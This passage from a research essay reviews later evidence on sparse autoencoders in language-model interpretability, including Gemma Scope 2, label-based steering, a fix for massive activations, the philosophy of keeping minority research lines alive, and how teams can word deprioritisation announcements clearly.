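More than a year and a half of further research on SAEs has produced mixed results. If SAEs simply did not work, researchers should have found little use for them and had little success in repairing them.

#### The release of Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers ten versions of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every version has at least twelve SAEs, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two sizes and two levels of sparsity. The collection also contains transcoders and tools for following concepts across several layers.

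Google DeepMind's technical paper attributes the release to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team also applied what it had learned earlier in the year by fine-tuning the SAEs for chat models on the models' own responses. A strong version of its new frequency penalty eliminated every latent active more than 10% of the time.

The release is strong evidence that DeepMind had not found SAEs useless, since the team is unlikely to have built so many copies of a useless tool. It is much weaker evidence that SAEs beat simpler methods. The technical paper lists that as an open problem, including whether there are practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines, and how they would perform. The team also wrote that it was "less excited" about fundamental research into new SAE designs, in line with its decision in March.

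However, the boundary the team had drawn is not perfectly clear. To build the tools that span several layers, the team developed a new way to start training them from single-layer SAEs without copying the same concept several times. An outsider could reasonably call this research on improving SAEs. The word "fundamental" left the team room to do such work, but it also made it harder for readers to know what the team had stopped doing.

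#### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think the good and bad results for SAEs come from two different kinds of task. In probing, steering and unlearning, researchers know in advance which concept they want to detect, add or remove, and SAEs have usually lost to simpler methods. SAEs have done better in tasks where researchers want to find out which concepts matter. In December 2025, the DeepMind team drew much the same distinction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

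One of their examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, such as asking a language model directly or looking for telling words and phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

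In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used close relatives of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished a first line ending in "it", a component for "rabbit" was already active, and the second line ended with that word. The model seemed to have planned its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on its activations. They would have had trouble training a probe to find this, because they would first have had to guess that the model was representing "rabbit".

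Peng and colleagues also explain why an imperfect SAE can be good enough for discovery. Suppose a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests. A classifier built on that latent will make mistakes. But a researcher who only wants an idea can read the latent's description, directly label which headlines are about protests, and check whether those headlines get more clicks. The latent's gaps don't affect this check, so the researcher can still find out if the idea is wrong.

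All this supports DeepMind's decision not to rely on SAEs for detecting harmful requests. It also limits what we can conclude from that decision, since the main negative results did not come from tests of discovery. But Peng and colleagues separated discovery from other uses of SAEs after the results were in. They rely mainly on two studies with good results, and Movva, who led one of them, is also a lead author of their paper. Simple methods can be good at discovery too, as the text search in Marks's auditing game showed, so SAEs also need to beat baselines there, as they did in the headline study.

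Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks already knows what to look for.

#### Steering with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that steering with SAEs had worked badly in AxBench because the latents were poorly labeled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users tag their own posts by topic. For each latent, the researchers measured how often it was active in each post, then looked for the tag that best matched. After screening out latents that seemed unlikely to affect what the model wrote, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

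Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Google's Gemma 2 9B model with each of these latents while it followed 20 ordinary instructions. AxBench had used the same steering strength for every latent, but they chose a strength for each one, using separate responses to choose it and to score it. They developed the method on one layer of the model and seven of the forums, then tried it on a second layer and four more forums. On several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench.

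Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in their title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting, perhaps the simplest baseline, still did better. Their comparison with LoRA also has a weakness, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their new concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but they did not test it on the new concepts.

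Jørgensen and Hansen tested tags for which the SAE already had a well-matched latent, but someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept has no guarantee that the SAE contains a latent for it. The study does show that AxBench understated what well-chosen latents can do, so the benchmark's scores are not a final verdict on SAE steering. But it gives the DeepMind team little reason to regret its decision, because prompting is easier and still works better. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering a form of "*controlled* damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

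#### Repairing a defect

Two SAEs can learn quite different latents from the same model and data if their training starts from different random values. A commenter on the *SAE vs. RepE* post had listed this among the problems worth working on. Delisle and Tan explained part of it and found a fix in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026).

Researchers trained SAEs on ten language models, usually five times per model, and ranked the latents by how much worse the model predicted text without them. In the worst-affected models, on average about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, even though one would expect the most important latents to appear in every run. The average for 50 latents chosen at random was about 27.

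The cause was a few enormous values in the models' activations, which put most of the variation along a single direction, up to 99.9% of it in one model. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and each run used a different one. These latents looked important because removing one disrupted the rest of the combination.

The same direction made the SAEs seem more accurate than they were. If an SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, and that direction accounts for a share w of the variation, then

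error on everything else ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

If the dominant direction accounts for 90% of the variation and the reported error is 2%, the SAE is missing about 20% of the rest. One real SAE seemed to capture 99.96% of the variation but missed a third of what lay outside the dominant direction. This supports the DeepMind team's complaint that such scores are a poor guide to progress. In Gemma Scope 2's SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall error.

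Delisle and Tan repaired the defect by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. When inserted into the language models, the repaired SAEs also did up to 44% less damage to the models' predictions. This is good evidence against the idea that SAEs are beyond repair, and the kind of project the DeepMind team had recommended.

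The repair does little to undermine the 2025 results, though. DeepMind's experiment and most of the other studies used Gemma 2 models, and in the two Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan tested, 87% and 92% of the top latents already reappeared from run to run before the repair. Delisle and Tan also compared probes built on repaired and ordinary latents on four text-classification tasks, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Improving the SAEs therefore did not produce better probes, much as Kantamneni and Engels had warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Many of the less important latents also still differed from run to run.

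### Keeping a few people on an unpopular method

If everyone had left SAEs in March 2025, nobody would have found this repair. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has made a general argument for keeping some researchers on methods that most of their colleagues doubt. In his simulations, scientists repeatedly try whichever of two methods looks better to them and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. If they share everything quickly, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to drop the better method. After that, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

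A group that tests a new method only a few times is quite likely to drop it even if it is better than the established one. Suppose the established method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%, though nobody knows this yet. If the group tries the new method five times and drops it if it succeeds less than half the time, it will drop the better method 32% of the time. If a few people continue until they have made 20 attempts in total, the chance of this mistake falls to 13%. But if the new method succeeds only 40% of the time, the 15 extra attempts will produce an average of 1.5 fewer successes than the established method would have.

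Stomach ulcers are a common example. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and found none. Doctors largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but Palmer's method could not detect the kind responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s when they discovered *Helicobacter pylori*. Scholars disagree about how much Palmer's study led doctors to abandon the idea and whether they had good reasons to do so. Still, the case shows that a large negative study can mislead if everyone relies on the same faulty method.

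The main objection is that supporters of any failing method could use this argument to keep it going indefinitely. In the passages quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman wants variety to last long enough to prevent hasty rejection, but not so long that it stops scientists from settling on one course. A group can preserve variety by giving its members less information or by having members with very strong initial opinions. Either can help, but together they make the variety too stable and leave the group worse off than either would alone.

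This suggests that teams should keep announcing their decisions and let the variety come from researchers who have strong reasons to disagree. Withholding bad news from those researchers would only help them persist too long. The field hardly needs to recruit them for SAEs, since many researchers were still publishing on SAEs in 2026, and Garriga-Alonso wrote *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* in defence of the method. Zollman's argument is a reason not to push the remaining researchers out, but it does not show that there should be more of them.

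### What better wording can prevent

The DeepMind notes stated the scope of the decision and what might reverse it. The newsletter still misreported the decision, so careful wording cannot prevent every misreading.

The team was partly responsible for some of the stronger readings. The announcement's title, which ends "Deprioritising SAE Research", left out both "fundamental" and "for the moment", and many people see only a title. The team also wrote that SAEs might never be a "gamechanger" and that the field had probably over-invested in them. Readers who concluded that DeepMind wanted the field as a whole to do less work on SAEs had understood the announcement correctly. Better wording should still express that pessimism and make clear what it applies to.

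Nobody seems to have tested which wording works best. An easy test would be to show people different versions of an announcement and ask them what the team had decided. Until someone does this, the known misreadings are the best guide to wording.

A team could publish the result and the decision in separate posts. Nanda had found it awkward to present a general change of view alongside one experiment, and separate posts would let people cite the experiment without appearing to endorse the decision. If someone later found a mistake in the experiment, it would also be clearer that the decision had other support. But more people would probably read about the decision than about the evidence, and some would count the two posts as independent bad news. Separate posts also would not have prevented the newsletter's mistake, which was about the decision itself. For most teams, two clearly labelled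 parts of one post would bring much of the benefit with less risk.

A one-sentence statement of scope that includes what is not changing is more promising. The DeepMind team came close in its summary, but wrote only that it would be "exploring other directions", which an outsider could take to mean leaving interpretability altogether. The team could have written: "For now, our team will do less research on improving sparse autoencoders, but we will keep using them and will continue our other interpretability research." The last part addresses the newsletter's error. MIRI could likewise have avoided some confusion by stating that its agent foundations work would continue.

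The sentence should come first, and the title should agree with it. The sentence also has to make sense to people outside the field, who may not know that SAEs are only one of the tools used in mechanistic interpretability. Other writers may still shorten it or get it wrong, but anyone who notices can correct them by quoting the original sentence.

A follow-up on a stated date would also help later readers. The phrase "for the moment" in the March 2025 notes gives no end date, so someone who finds the notes in December 2026 cannot tell from them whether the decision still stands. The team wrote in the notes that it hoped to explain its doubts about SAEs in more detail "soon", and did so more than eight months later in a long post about its wider strategy. It also repeated its decision in the announcement of Gemma Scope 2. Neither was a scheduled review, and a reader of the original notes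 would have had to know to look for them.

The newsletter's mistake appeared only seven weeks after the notes, so a follow-up would have come too late to prevent it. But a follow-up linked from the top of the original post could still keep readers from mistaking an old decision for a current one. In March 2026, for example, the DeepMind team could have reported in a few paragraphs that it had released a new collection of SAEs but still did not plan to do fundamental research on them, and said whether anything published since had come close to changing its mind.
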